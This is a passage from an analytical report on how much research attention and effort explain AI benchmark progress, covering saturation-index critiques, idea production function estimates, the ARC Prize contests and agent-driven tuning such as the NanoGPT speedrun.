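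The paper's noise formula has √n where the usual one has n. The change was meant to keep a few huge benchmarks from dominating the results, but it makes a 500-question test count as one with about 22 questions. With the usual formula, the noise on MATH-500 would be 0.7 points and the index 0.14, which the paper would class as low. In the paper's own check, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same class under both formulas. Their order changed much less (rank correlation 0.92). The choice of formula therefore matters a great deal for the claim that nearly half of all benchmarks are saturated, and less for the correlations with attention.

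At first sight, benchmarks with more citations had a higher index. But older benchmarks have had more time to collect citations, and once Akhtar and colleagues allowed for age, the links were weak:

| Measure of attention | Rank correlation with the index | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Citations | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Growth rate of citations | 0.13 | 0.37 |
| Appearances in technical reports | 0.05 | 0.73 |

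The p-value is the chance of seeing a correlation at least this strong, positive or negative, if there were no real link. None of the three correlations is statistically significant at the usual threshold of 0.05.

These results are often only indirectly relevant to attention, because the index does not measure how fast a record rises. Suppose the five best models on a 500-question test score between 49% and 50% one year, and their successors score between 79% and 80% the next. The record has risen by 30 points, but the index is above 0.99 in both years. On LiveBench, whose makers regularly update its questions, the top five scores lay within about one point of each other, at around 79%. This gives an index of 0.99, even though there is plenty of room left for improvement. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, the top five scores spanned 11.4 points and the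 index was 0.22, but neither benchmark's index shows how fast its record rose.

Age is harder to interpret. The index averaged 0.51 for benchmarks less than two years old and 0.60 for those more than five years old, but the difference was not statistically significant. In a regression that included all the properties, however, age and the number of test questions had the most consistent links with the index. The link with the number of questions results partly from how the index is calculated, since the formula includes that number and having more questions reduces the noise.

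Akhtar and colleagues suggest that scores on older benchmarks converge because developers have optimised against the same tests year after year. If so, age is a measure of attention, perhaps a better one than citations, and controlling for it would remove much of the signal and leave mainly the errors in the citation counts. But older benchmarks have also been used to test more generations of improving models, which would bring the top scores together near the ceiling even if nobody had tuned for the tests. Age alone cannot separate the two explanations, and Akhtar and colleagues accept that their analysis does not identify the cause.

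### Why people choose one benchmark over another

Popular and neglected benchmarks are hard to compare because researchers don't choose between them at random. They look for problems on which they can expect results. On SWE-bench, the first entries came from universities and solved at most about 20% of the problems. Companies and other groups joined from May and June 2024, when there was already a working approach to build on. If benchmarks where progress is easier attract more researchers, popular ones will improve faster even when the newcomers add nothing, and the comparison will exaggerate the effect of attention.

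Other choices by researchers make popular benchmarks appear to improve more slowly. Researchers leave a benchmark once they have solved it, and some choose problems because they are hard. A famous, difficult benchmark would get a lot of attention while its record improved slowly.

Work on one benchmark can also raise the record on another. Storks and colleagues describe an experiment with SocialIQA, a set of 45,000 questions about social situations. Its creators trained models on these questions, then on two much smaller tests of common sense, COPA and the Winograd Schema Challenge. The models beat the existing records on both smaller tests, which would therefore have made poor controls for SocialIQA.

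Abandoned benchmarks are also hard to study because they leave little data. Of the 3,765 benchmarks that Ott and colleagues collected, only 1,935, or 51%, had results from three or more dates. The rest have too few dates to show much of a trend. Studies tend to leave such benchmarks out. Storks and colleagues included only benchmarks with a leaderboard and a human score, and Akhtar and colleagues took most of theirs from lists that developers were already using. The benchmarks these studies call unpopular have therefore usually received some attention, just less than the others.

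The record on SWE-bench Lite stopped rising when people stopped submitting results to it. In mid-November 2024, Lite and SWE-bench Verified had 41 entries each. By 18 September 2025, Verified had 133 and Lite had 79, with none added to Lite since 27 June. The record was then 60.3% on Lite and 76.8% on Verified.

OpenAI built Verified by removing problems that seemed too hard or impossible, so it was easier from the start, and it would be a mistake to attribute this 16.5-point difference to attention. Refact.ai, a small company, scored 60.0% on Lite and 70.4% on Verified with nearly the same combination of models, which suggests that the easier problems account for about ten points of the difference.

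Attention may explain some of the rest simply because a benchmark's record can't rise once people stop running new systems on it, however good those systems become. Running a newer agent on Lite would probably have raised its record without any new research. That kind of gap is much easier to close than one that takes years of tuning.

### What a weak correlation can rule out

About 60 benchmarks are too few to estimate a correlation very precisely. The correlation of 0.22 for citations has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.05 to 0.45, and the correlation of 0.05 for technical reports has one of roughly −0.2 to 0.3. If the true correlation were 0.3, a study of this size would find no significant link about 40% of the time. The results still make a very strong link unlikely, at least between these proxies for attention and how closely top scores crowd together on benchmarks that developers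 already use.

The choice of sample can hide a good deal more. Suppose that attention and progress have a correlation of r across all benchmarks, and that a study includes only the better-known ones, among which attention varies k times as much as it does overall. If the relationship is a straight line with even scatter, the study should find

correlation in the sample = k × r / √(1 − r² + k² × r²)

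With r = 0.5 and k = 0.5, the expected correlation is 0.28. Errors in the proxy reduce it further. If only half of the variation in citations within the sample reflects real differences in attention, the expected correlation is multiplied by √0.5 and falls to 0.20, which is almost exactly what Akhtar and colleagues found for citations.

These values of r and k are invented, and the data are also consistent with a true correlation of zero. A larger sample of the same kind would narrow the interval but wouldn't remove either problem. Better evidence has to come from tracking the same benchmark as the number of people working on it changes, such as when someone offers a prize, or from estimating how much each additional researcher contributes.

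## How much progress does each extra researcher buy?

Economists have long studied how much faster results come when more people do research in a whole industry, usually with an equation called the idea production function. This report applies the same question to benchmarks.

### The idea production function

Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022), in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, write it as

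dA/dt = B · K^β · L^γ · A^θ

- A is the level of technology, or the stock of useful ideas, and dA/dt is what researchers add to it per unit of time.
- K is research capital, which in AI is mainly computing power.
- L is research labour.
- B is a constant that sets the overall productivity of research.
- β and γ measure how strongly progress responds to capital and to labour.
- θ measures how existing ideas affect the search for new ones. It is positive if earlier discoveries help, and negative if researchers have already made the easy ones.

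If γ were 1, twice as many researchers would make twice as much progress. Most estimates are lower, partly because researchers duplicate each other's work. With γ = 0.4, a value that Besiroglu and colleagues chose after surveying earlier estimates, doubling the number of researchers increases progress by 32% (2^0.4 ≈ 1.32).

Dividing both sides by the effort term gives progress per unit of effective effort:

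(dA/dt) / (K^β · L^γ) = B · A^θ

Multiplying this by any other level of effort gives the rate of progress at that level. For Birch, the invented benchmark whose teams grew from ten to two hundred, the answer depends heavily on γ if we leave out each team's computing power.

| γ | Gain from doubling the teams | Gain from 20 times as many | Pace with the original ten teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 15% | 1.8-fold | 55% of actual |
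| 0.4 | 32% | 3.3-fold | 30% of actual |
| 0.8 | 74% | 11-fold | 9% of actual |
| 1.0 | 100% | 20-fold | 5% of actual |

This calculation takes the current stock of ideas as given. Ten teams working alone from the start would have had fewer ideas to build on by now but more easy ones left to find, and θ determines which effect matters more.

Dividing the original equation by A gives the growth rate of technology, which is proportional to A^(θ−1). If θ is below 1, each further 1% of improvement takes more effort than the last. Economists combine the two exponents into the return to research:

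r = γ / (1 − θ)

The exponent γ describes the immediate effect of extra researchers, and r describes the long-run effect. If the number of researchers doubles and stays doubled, technology will eventually be 2^r times as advanced as it would otherwise have been. When technology and research effort both grow at steady rates, r is the growth rate of technology divided by the growth rate of research effort, so many published estimates use only those two rates.

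### More researchers, the same pace

The best-known application is *Are ideas getting harder to find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020). It measures research productivity as the growth rate of a technology divided by the effective number of researchers, which is total research spending divided by a researcher's wage. The density of computer chips doubled about every two years for half a century, but keeping that pace required more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The paper also reports similar declines in research productivity in agriculture, medicine and the American economy as a whole.

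Clancy's *Innovation gets (mostly) harder* summarises a comparable study of machine learning, Besiroglu's 2020 master's thesis. Besiroglu measured research effort by counting the different authors who published on a subject in two large databases of papers, and measured progress by benchmark results, including 56 measures in computer vision. The number of vision authors grew about tenfold, but the rate of progress did not visibly increase, so progress per author fell by roughly 90%. He found the same pattern in language processing and in machine learning on graphs.

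Even if progress stays steady while the number of authors grows, the extra authors may have contributed. With γ = 0.4, ten times as many authors should make progress 2.5 times as fast. If they only kept up the old pace, the problems must have become about 2.5 times harder, and without the newcomers progress would have slowed to 40% of what it was. In that case, attention was responsible for most of the later progress. If γ is zero, the record would have risen just as fast without the newcomers. Steady progress and a rising number of authors fit both cases equally well.

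Guzey and Rischel have questioned what Bloom and colleagues measured, according to *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, Clancy's review for the OECD. They argue that technology advances mostly through entirely new kinds of product, so each existing technology can become harder to improve while research as a whole remains as productive as ever. Bloom and colleagues had looked at broader measures, such as years of life saved by medicine and company sales, and these also required more and more research. But sales are a rough measure of innovation, since a company can increase them by entering a new market with its old products.

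The objection applies to benchmarks too. Many vision researchers work on problems that none of the 56 measures cover, and if their share has grown, the effort behind the benchmark results rose less than the number of authors did. But this would explain the whole decline only if the share of authors whose work contributes to those measures had fallen by about 90%. Clancy makes the same kind of calculation for corn, where research effort rose between 6-fold and 20-fold, and doubts that the share devoted to higher yields fell by the 83% to 95% required.

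### People and computing power in 151 vision models

Besiroglu's thesis counted researchers but didn't account for the computers they used. Besiroglu and colleagues later tried to separate the effects of the two. They collected 151 models that researchers had published between 2012 and 2021 and tested on ImageNet or on MS COCO, a benchmark for locating objects in photographs. They used 136 of these models in their regressions.

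They took A to be the odds of a correct answer, P / (1 − P), where P is the model's accuracy. The growth of A between two models is then

ln(new accuracy / old accuracy) + ln(old error / new error)

An improvement from 80% to 90% counts as 0.81 and one from 50% to 60% as 0.41, although both are ten percentage points. The old accuracy is the median score of the models that papers of the time treated as baselines.

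Human capital was harder to measure, so Besiroglu and colleagues gathered data on the researchers behind 49,251 machine-learning papers, such as their earlier publications, citations, grants to their departments and the rank of their institutions. They then trained a neural network to predict how often others would cite each paper and how prestigious its journal or conference would be. The network had to compress its information about each team into a single number, which served as the team's human capital. On 4,081 papers not used in training, it explained more than 55% of the variation in these outcomes, four to five times as much as common measures such as the number of earlier citations.

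| Data | Exponent for computing power (β) | Exponent for human capital (γ) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 96 models | 0.11–0.14 | 0.25–0.35 |
| MS COCO, 40 models | 0.25 | 0.32–0.35 |
| Both | 0.15–0.18 | 0.28–0.30 |

In the combined data, doubling computing power is associated with 11% to 13% faster progress, and doubling human capital with 21% to 23%. The exponents imply that a laboratory should spend 29% to 44% of its research budget on computing, while American universities spend about 4% of theirs on equipment.

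Human capital has a larger exponent than computing power, but computing power grew much faster. Besiroglu and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power behind milestone models doubled about every six months. At that rate it quadruples each year, which would have sped up progress by 22% to 28%. Slightly more than doubling a team's human capital would have had about the same effect. A study that counts only authors over such a period will attribute to them much of the progress that came from computing power.

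These exponents also do not directly measure the effect of attention. The regressions compare papers from the same year to test whether better teams with more computing power beat the baseline by more. They provide little evidence about what happens to a record when another hundred teams of the same quality join, since that affects every paper in the year at once. Besiroglu and colleagues acknowledge that human capital has no natural unit, so "twice the human capital" does not mean twice the researchers. The measure draws on grants and institutional rank, so it may partly reflect funding, which also buys computing power.

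### Why the same history fits many answers

Suppose a field's staff doubles every year and its computing power quadruples. With β = 0.2 and γ = 0.4, the effort term grows by a factor of 4^0.2 × 2^0.4 = 1.74 a year. It grows at the same rate with β = 0.4 and γ = 0, or with β = 0 and γ = 0.8. No amount of data from this field could distinguish the three cases, even though extra researchers contribute nothing to the growth in the second case and all of it in the third.

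Real series are less regular, but often not by much. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, a survey of methods, give a rule of thumb for estimating two exponents separately when the variables behind them have a correlation of ρ:

effective number of observations = actual number × (1 − ρ²)

In the data that Bloom and colleagues used for the American economy, research input and productivity have a correlation of 0.974, so the 67 annual observations carry only about as much information as three independent ones. Erdil and colleagues could still estimate r at around 0.25 if they assumed that research has some positive effect, but they could not statistically reject the possibility that it has none (p = 0.13). They regard this as a serious weakness in the case that ideas are getting harder to find. With so little information, the test could hardly have shown much either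 way, so the result is not evidence that research is useless.

Erdil and colleagues had better data on Stockfish, a chess program that volunteers have improved for years. The input was the number of test runs per day on the project's shared computers, and the output was how much less computing the program needed to play equally well. They estimated an exponent of 0.39 for the input and a return of 0.83. Doubling the tests would speed up progress by 31% at once and eventually make the program about 1.8 times as efficient as it would otherwise have been. Dividing the growth rate of efficiency, 55% a year, by that of tests, 23% a year, instead gives a return of 2.4, almost three times as high.

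*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses the chess result as its starting point for research labour and describes the input as human labour. But the input is the number of tests, which is closer to a measure of tuning effort and can rise when the same volunteers get more computers.

Effort also depends on how much success researchers expect, which can bias these estimates in either direction, just as it distorts comparisons between popular and neglected benchmarks. Erdil and colleagues looked for an instrument, something that affects progress only by changing the amount of effort, but found no convincing one for chess.

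The unit used to measure progress can reverse the result. The winning error rate on ImageNet fell from 16.4% to 11.7% in 2013, when 24 teams competed, and to 6.7% in 2014, when 36 did. Progress per team fell by 29% between the two years when measured in percentage points, but rose by 10% when measured in logarithms of the error rate. Clancy gives a similar example from farming. Between 1980 and 2008, American agricultural research stayed roughly constant while corn yields rose by a steady 1.5 bushels per acre each year. Because yields were higher by the end, the same annual gain had fallen from 1.5% to 1.0% of the yield. Bloom and colleagues would count this as falling research productivity, but their critics would not.

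The odds formula sets the highest possible benchmark score at 100%, but wrong labels can lower that ceiling. If the ceiling is actually 92%, the rise from 80% to 90% closes most of the remaining gap, and the formula adjusted for that ceiling gives a gain of 1.91 instead of 0.81. An analyst who assumed a 100% ceiling would therefore underestimate what the last few researchers had achieved.

### Estimates from the leading laboratories

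Recent work on returns to AI research mostly measures progress by software efficiency, the reduction in computing power needed to reach a given level of performance. Erdil and colleagues estimated a return of 1.4 for computer vision, with a 90% interval from 0.8 to 2.4. They used author counts and a single figure for progress, a doubling of efficiency every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite later central estimates from 1.2 to 1.9 for three fields of AI research. They are interested in whether the return is above 1 because, above that level, AI systems that did all the research could keep accelerating their own improvement if nothing else held them back.

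Those later estimates come from Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, which also gives reasons to distrust them. Paper counts miss ideas that arrive from other fields, while figures for one laboratory's staff miss research done elsewhere. Ho and Whitfill also made an estimate with data from AI companies, where software efficiency grew at a rate of about 1.1 a year, staff at 0.85 and computing power at 1.3. (These are logarithmic rates and correspond to annual growth of about 3-fold, 2.3-fold and 3.7-fold.) They gave computing power two thirds of the weight in research. The return then depends on what one does with the computers:

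| Question | Calculation | Return |
|---|---|---|
| What if staff were the only input? | 1.1 / 0.85 | 1.3 |
| What do staff and computers achieve together? | 1.1 / (⅓ × 0.85 + ⅔ × 1.3) | 0.96 |
| What do extra staff achieve with the same computers? | ⅓ × 0.96 | 0.32 |

A permanent doubling of staff would eventually make software about 2.5 times as efficient by the first calculation, but only 1.25 times as efficient by the last. The last calculation is more relevant to a benchmark that suddenly attracts more people if the newcomers have to share the existing computers. Newcomers who bring their own computers will add more.

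Even the one-third share assumes that people can partly make up for missing computing power. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Wu tried to measure this by estimating the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing from changes in wages and computing prices. The elasticity is high when one input can easily replace the other and zero when the two are needed in fixed proportions. In one pair of checks, the estimate was 2.6 when they counted total research computing, and about zero when they counted the number of experiments that computing could support at the scale of the largest models. The first estimate implies that a laboratory could make up for a shortage of computers by hiring more researchers, while the second implies that extra researchers would add nothing without extra computers.

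Some forecasters avoid the problem by choosing one input. In the main model of *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), progress depends only on computing power for experiments, on the grounds that this may be the real bottleneck and that it keeps the model simple. Besiroglu's thesis uses only the number of researchers. Where both inputs have grown together, either model can follow the past fairly well, but only Besiroglu's predicts that changing the number of researchers alone would affect progress.

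The measure of progress is just as uncertain. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) collected estimates of how fast software efficiency grows. For initial training, one study's estimates are 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold for the largest. The highest estimate, which covers the whole process of building a model, is 10-fold. If staff grow 2.5-fold a year and computing power 3.3-fold, in line with the figures they report, and staff again have a third of the weight, the joint return is 0.8 for efficiency growth of 2.5-fold a year, 1.0 for threefold and 2.1 for tenfold. Dividing research spending by wages, as Bloom and colleagues did, would not help much, because computing prices fall quickly while wages do not. Cunningham and colleagues also found no data on how much computing power companies spend on running AI models as researchers,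 an input that a count of human staff leaves out.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most of the measured gain in efficiency might come from better training data rather than new algorithms, and that much of the rest might come from a handful of methods that save more computing power the larger the model is. Researchers may have invented such a method years earlier, with its benefits appearing only as companies bought more computers. Regressing yearly progress on yearly headcount would then attribute the gain to the wrong researchers.

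Ho and Whitfill conclude that more historical data of this kind will not settle the question, and they propose experiments. In one, a company would randomly assign computing budgets to its research teams and compare their progress.

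## What happens when effort suddenly arrives at a neglected benchmark?

A prize competition can bring thousands of people to a benchmark within days, which makes it a rough natural experiment. If the record suddenly rises faster and nothing else has changed, attention is the likely cause. But that condition rarely holds in AI, because better models come out every few months. The most useful cases are therefore those where people put very different amounts of work into the same model.

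### ARC before the prize

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, published the puzzle collection ARC in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, at most 30 cells wide and 30 high. The same unstated rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. It might fill every enclosed area with yellow. The solver then gets a new first grid and must produce the second with every cell correct. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026) describes the current rules, which allow two attempts at each grid. Chollet kept some puzzles secret so that nobody could prepare a system for their particular rules.

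About 900 teams entered the first contest on Kaggle in 2020, and the best of them solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles. Over the next four years the record rose only to 33%. Language models improved a lot in that time, but OpenAI's GPT-4o, one of the best available in mid-2024, solved only about 5% when prompted directly with the puzzles.

### The 2024 prize

On 11 June 2024, Chollet and Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the software company Zapier, launched ARC Prize, a contest with more than a million dollars in prizes. ARC Prize's *Community Newsletter 1* (2024) reported 4,406 entrants on Kaggle and a new record of 39% after 11 days.

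The newcomers can hardly have had time to contribute to those six points. Only 183 teams had submitted anything by then, and the record came from Jack Cole, Mohammed Osman and Michael Hodel, who had worked on ARC since well before the prize. The money may have made them work harder or submit sooner.

The rest of the contest is better evidence. By the end, 1,430 teams had made 17,789 entries and the record stood at 55.5%, according to ARC Prize (2024). The record rose 22.5 points in five months, after rising 13 points in the previous four years. At least seven startups had also switched their priorities to ARC, and several large companies had begun internal projects, so the count of Kaggle teams understates how much effort arrived.

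Contest entries had to run without internet access on limited hardware, which ruled out commercial models. Many of the best entries used test-time training, in which a system adjusts its own weights on each puzzle's example pairs before solving it. ARC Prize's *2024 Progress on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that this made one MIT system six times as accurate as the same kind of model with ordinary fine-tuning. The MIT researchers then joined a group from Cornell, trained on 400,000 artificial ARC puzzles and reached 47.5% on a separate leaderboard with looser limits. Training on imitation puzzles is a very clear way to produce a task-specific gain.

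The contest has no control group, since nobody tracked a similar set of puzzles without a prize. Better free models also came out during the contest. The team that won the main prize money built its system on one of them, which Nvidia released in August, two months after the contest started.

On the leaderboard with looser limits, we can compare scores from the same model. Within a week of the launch, Ryan Greenblatt had GPT-4o write thousands of small programs for each puzzle, test them on the example pairs and revise them. This scored 43%, and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists the cost as $40,000. GPT-4o was a month old, and its weights were the same as when it scored 5%. In December, Jeremy Berman did something similar with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. His program generated up to 500 candidate programs per puzzle, kept those that fitted the examples best and asked the model for variations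 on them. This raised the score from 14% to 53.6% and cost $2,900.

Two days after ARC Prize published Berman's result, OpenAI announced that a preview of its o3 model had scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. The model was general-purpose, but OpenAI had trained it on three quarters of ARC's public training puzzles. Customers received a different version of o3 in April 2025, which scored only a little over 50% at its medium setting. OpenAI never published a score for the preview model without the ARC training, so it is unclear how much of the result came from general capability and how much from that training.

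### New puzzles and a bigger crowd

ARC Prize responded in March 2025 with ARC-AGI-2, which has the same format but harder rules. Leading models initially scored in the low single digits. The 2025 contest drew 1,455 teams and 15,154 entries, almost the same as the year before, and the winner scored 24% (ARC Prize, 2025). Similar amounts of attention can therefore produce different gains in score.

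Participation grew in 2026. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports 8,466 teams and 98,208 entries across two contests, one of them on a new benchmark. The best score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24.03% to 91.25%, and four teams passed the 85% target.

Nearly six times as many teams competed, but they also had much better models to start from. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, a free model from August 2026, scored 42.4% on ARC-AGI-2 with no special preparation by contestants, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. That beat the previous year's winner, although ARC Prize ran the model outside the contest's hardware limits. A good part of the 67-point rise therefore probably came from better models that anyone could download.

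*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 87.22% on the contest's running leaderboard. The entry fit a model with 176 billion parameters onto four modest graphics cards by removing parts of the network and storing much of the rest at three bits per number. Several agents then wrote and tested programs for each puzzle, and another agent revised their answers. Frieder attributes the result to many such engineering choices together, not to any single one.

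Systems that don't use a language model come closest to showing what effort achieved without better language models. The best known in 2025, the Tiny Recursive Model, had 7 million parameters and scored about 8% on ARC-AGI-2. Faisal reports that in 2026 a network with 76 million parameters, also trained from scratch, scored 35.69%. The two scores come from different sets of puzzles and the newer network is larger, but its abilities can't have come from progress in language models.

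In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger (2026) used no neural network. Their program searches for short rules that explain the example grids, an approach few leading teams still relied on. It solved 13.33% of the public puzzles for $0.000035 each. Combined with the 2025 winning system, which had beaten more than 1,400 teams, it scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard, probably several points more than the winning system would have scored alone.

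### One date, several amounts of work

In December 2025, ARC Prize had results on hidden ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for unmodified commercial models, a commercial model inside a purpose-built system, and a small system from the contest.

| System | Score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Contest winner, built for ARC | 24% | $0.20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, untouched | 31% | $0.81 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, untouched | 37.6% | $2.20 |
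| Gemini 3 Pro inside Poetiq's system | 54% | about $30 |

Poetiq is a startup that wrapped Google's model in a refinement loop. The model proposes a solution, the system checks it against the example pairs, and the model uses the errors to try again. This added 23 points without any change to the model. Luck is an unlikely explanation. With 120 hidden puzzles, the standard error of the difference between two independent scores of 31% and 54% is

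√(0.31 × 0.69 / 120 + 0.54 × 0.46 / 120) ≈ 0.062, or 6.2 points

so the gain is almost four standard errors.

But the refined system cost nearly 40 times as much per puzzle, so some of the gain may come from the extra computing rather than Poetiq's ideas. Google's slower version of the model, Gemini 3 Deep Think, scored about 45% at about $77 a puzzle, which suggests that Poetiq used computing more effectively. A cleaner control would be to run Gemini 3 Pro forty times on each puzzle and submit its two most common answers, for about the same $30.

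Poetiq reported a similar score using the loop with Claude Opus 4.5, at about $60 a puzzle, so the improvement was not limited to one model. It may not carry over to tasks outside ARC, though. ARC Prize described the refinement systems it had seen as specific to their domain. The loop also needs to check its own answers, and the worked examples in ARC puzzles make that unusually easy.

Poetiq's lead was short. Within a week OpenAI released GPT-5.2, which scored about 53% without any added method. Later that month Poetiq applied its method to GPT-5.2 and reached 75% on the public puzzles for under $8 per puzzle, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025). By June 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 89.2% on the hidden puzzles, also without any added method.

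An "untouched" model is one that outsiders have not refined, but its developers may have worked on the puzzles themselves. All four major American laboratories were quoting ARC scores when they released models. ARC Prize found that Gemini 3 Deep Think used ARC's numbering of colours correctly in its reasoning, though the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours. ARC Prize took this as strong evidence that the training data contained plenty of ARC material, but could not tell whether Google had included it on purpose. The gap between refined and untouched models therefore does not measure any attention the developers had already given ARC.

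### ARC-AGI-3 and the software around a model

In March 2026 ARC Prize replaced the static puzzles with small video games. The player sees a 64 × 64 grid and chooses from up to seven actions, but isn't told the rules or the goal. The score compares the number of actions the player takes on each level with the number a typical person needed. The news site The Decoder reported that the launch came with $2 million in prizes and that every leading model scored below 1% at the time.

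| Model, 2026 | Standard test software | With the developer's settings |
|---|---|---|
| Best at launch, March | 0.5% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July | 7.8% | |
| Claude Opus 5, July | 30.2% | |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November | 70.3% | 100% |

These scores are for hidden games. The standard software lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The developer's settings also preserve its hidden reasoning between moves and compress long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the higher-scoring run cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000. The settings aren't specific to ARC, so the 37-point difference comes from elicitation that could also help on other long tasks.

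The column for the standard software is the better guide to the models themselves. GPT-6 Astra scored 55 points more than GPT-5.6 Sol had two months earlier under the same conditions. More effort inside OpenAI could explain that gain, but more effort by outsiders cannot. OpenAI was paying attention to the benchmark. In July, puzzled by GPT-5.6 Sol's low scores, it had published *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

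Outsiders had meanwhile found far larger gains on the 25 public games. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on these games with the standard software and 38.3% with OpenAI's two settings. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, raised the score to 95.4% with a system called Schema, in which the model writes each game's rules as a program, tests the program against what has happened so far and uses it to plan. The general settings thus account for about 25 of the 82 points gained, and Schema's additions for the other 57.

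The 57-point figure is probably too high, for two reasons. When a game scored below 80, Zeng and colleagues reran it with more reasoning and kept the better result, so luck could raise the score as well as the extra reasoning. Anyone can also study the public games in advance. In April, ARC Prize listed a system that scored 95.3% on them after people had built as much of their own intelligence into it as they could. NVIDIA (2026) reported that its agent software took Claude Opus 5 from 30% to 100%, but the 30% matches the model's score on the hidden games, while the 100% is for the public ones.

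Success on the public games was also a poor guide to success on the hidden ones. One prize-winning entrant in an early round of the 2026 contest (ARC Prize, 2026) reported this. The entrant had built a generator of alternative moves and a judge to choose among them, but the best-scoring run had both switched off.

Two studies have better controls. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) compares its own system with an earlier prize winner on the same graphics card, to separate the effect of the method from that of computing power. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) examines why software written for ARC-AGI-3 can beat a general agent even when both have the relevant information about the games. The specialised software sorts its observations by level and attempt and has its own policy for when to restart a level, features that are useful in these games but perhaps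 nowhere else.

### Effort that money can buy

For most of ARC's history, more effort meant more people trying to solve it. AI agents can now make some of those attempts, and anyone who can pay to run them can use them on a benchmark that nobody has worked on for years.

*An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google did this for scientific problems. The system needs a task with a numerical score, and then proceeds as follows:

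1. A language model writes a first program for the task. The system runs the program and records its score.
2. The system picks one of the programs written so far and gives it to the model, with its score and sometimes with ideas from published papers.
3. The model rewrites the program to improve the score.
4. The system runs the new version and attaches it to the old one as a branch, so that the programs form a growing tree.
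5. It returns to the second step, hundreds of times or more, and finally keeps the best program.

The choice in the second step matters most. A system that always worked on the current best program could spend its whole budget on a dead end. Google's system adapts a rule from game-playing programs, which in simplified form is

priority = s + c × √N / (1 + n)

Here s is the program's rank among all those written so far, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. N is the total number of rewrites, n is the number that started from this program, and c sets how strongly the search favors programs with few rewrites. Suppose c is 0.1 and N is 100. The best program, after 30 rewrites, has a priority of 1.03. A program with a rank of 0.8 and only two rewrites has a priority of 1.13, so the system rewrites that one next. After a few failed rewrites, its priority falls and the search returns to the best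 program.

One test used a public leaderboard for methods that combine measurements of single cells from different laboratories. A good method removes the differences introduced by the laboratories and keeps the biological ones. The system produced 40 methods that beat every published method on the leaderboard, and the best improved on the previous leader by 14%. Several of the 40 combined two published methods for the first time. In another test, the system wrote 14 models that predicted American COVID-19 hospital admissions better than the official combined forecast of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

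Few specialists compete on such leaderboards, and each can test only a limited number of ideas. Google's comparison does not include a human team with the same number of scored trials, or the published methods after equally heavy tuning, which can change a ranking considerably. So it cannot show how much of the result came from the quality of the model's ideas and how much from the number it tried. The COVID-19 comparison has another weakness, because the system predicted past weeks while the official forecasters had worked in real time.

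### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun began in 2024 as a hobby contest. Entrants train a small language model on eight Nvidia H100 processors until it predicts a fixed sample of web text to a set accuracy, and the fastest time wins. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, provided the starting program, which took 45 minutes. Keller Jordan and a handful of others cut the time to about 5 minutes by late November 2024, and entrants got it below 3 minutes in 2025.

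The hardware and the target stayed the same, which is rare in AI and rules out two common explanations for a rising record. The organisers also ask for enough repeated runs to show that a new record reaches the target reliably, so a lucky run doesn't count. They do not record how many people tried or how many attempts failed. There is also no second speedrun, equally neglected at the start, that contestants left alone and that could be used for comparison.

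Some of the gains were useful elsewhere. In October 2024 Jordan introduced Muon, a new way of adjusting a network's weights during training, which cut training time by about a fifth. The Chinese company Moonshot AI later used a version of it to train Kimi K2, a model thousands of times larger. Other tricks depend on the small model, the short run or the particular processors.

In *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025), AI agents received the program behind one record and tried to find the improvement behind the next. Without hints, they saved at most about a fifth as much time as people had.

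By 2026, AI agents could find improvements that people had missed. That March, Karpathy left an agent for two days to tune the training recipe of nanochat, his small open-source chatbot. The agent changed the code, ran a short training session and kept the change if the model predicted text better. It tried about 700 changes and kept about 20, which together cut the time needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, from 2.02 hours to 1.80, or 11%. Karpathy thought he had already tuned the recipe well by hand, but the agent found, among other things, that he had left out a multiplier, which made the model's attention too diffuse.

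With 700 trials, some useless changes would look good by chance. Karpathy checked for this by applying the changes to a model twice as deep, where they still helped. He did not compare the agent with a person who spent the same two days and computing budget on the recipe, so the experiment cannot show whether the agent was more skilled than a person or just ran more tests than a person would.

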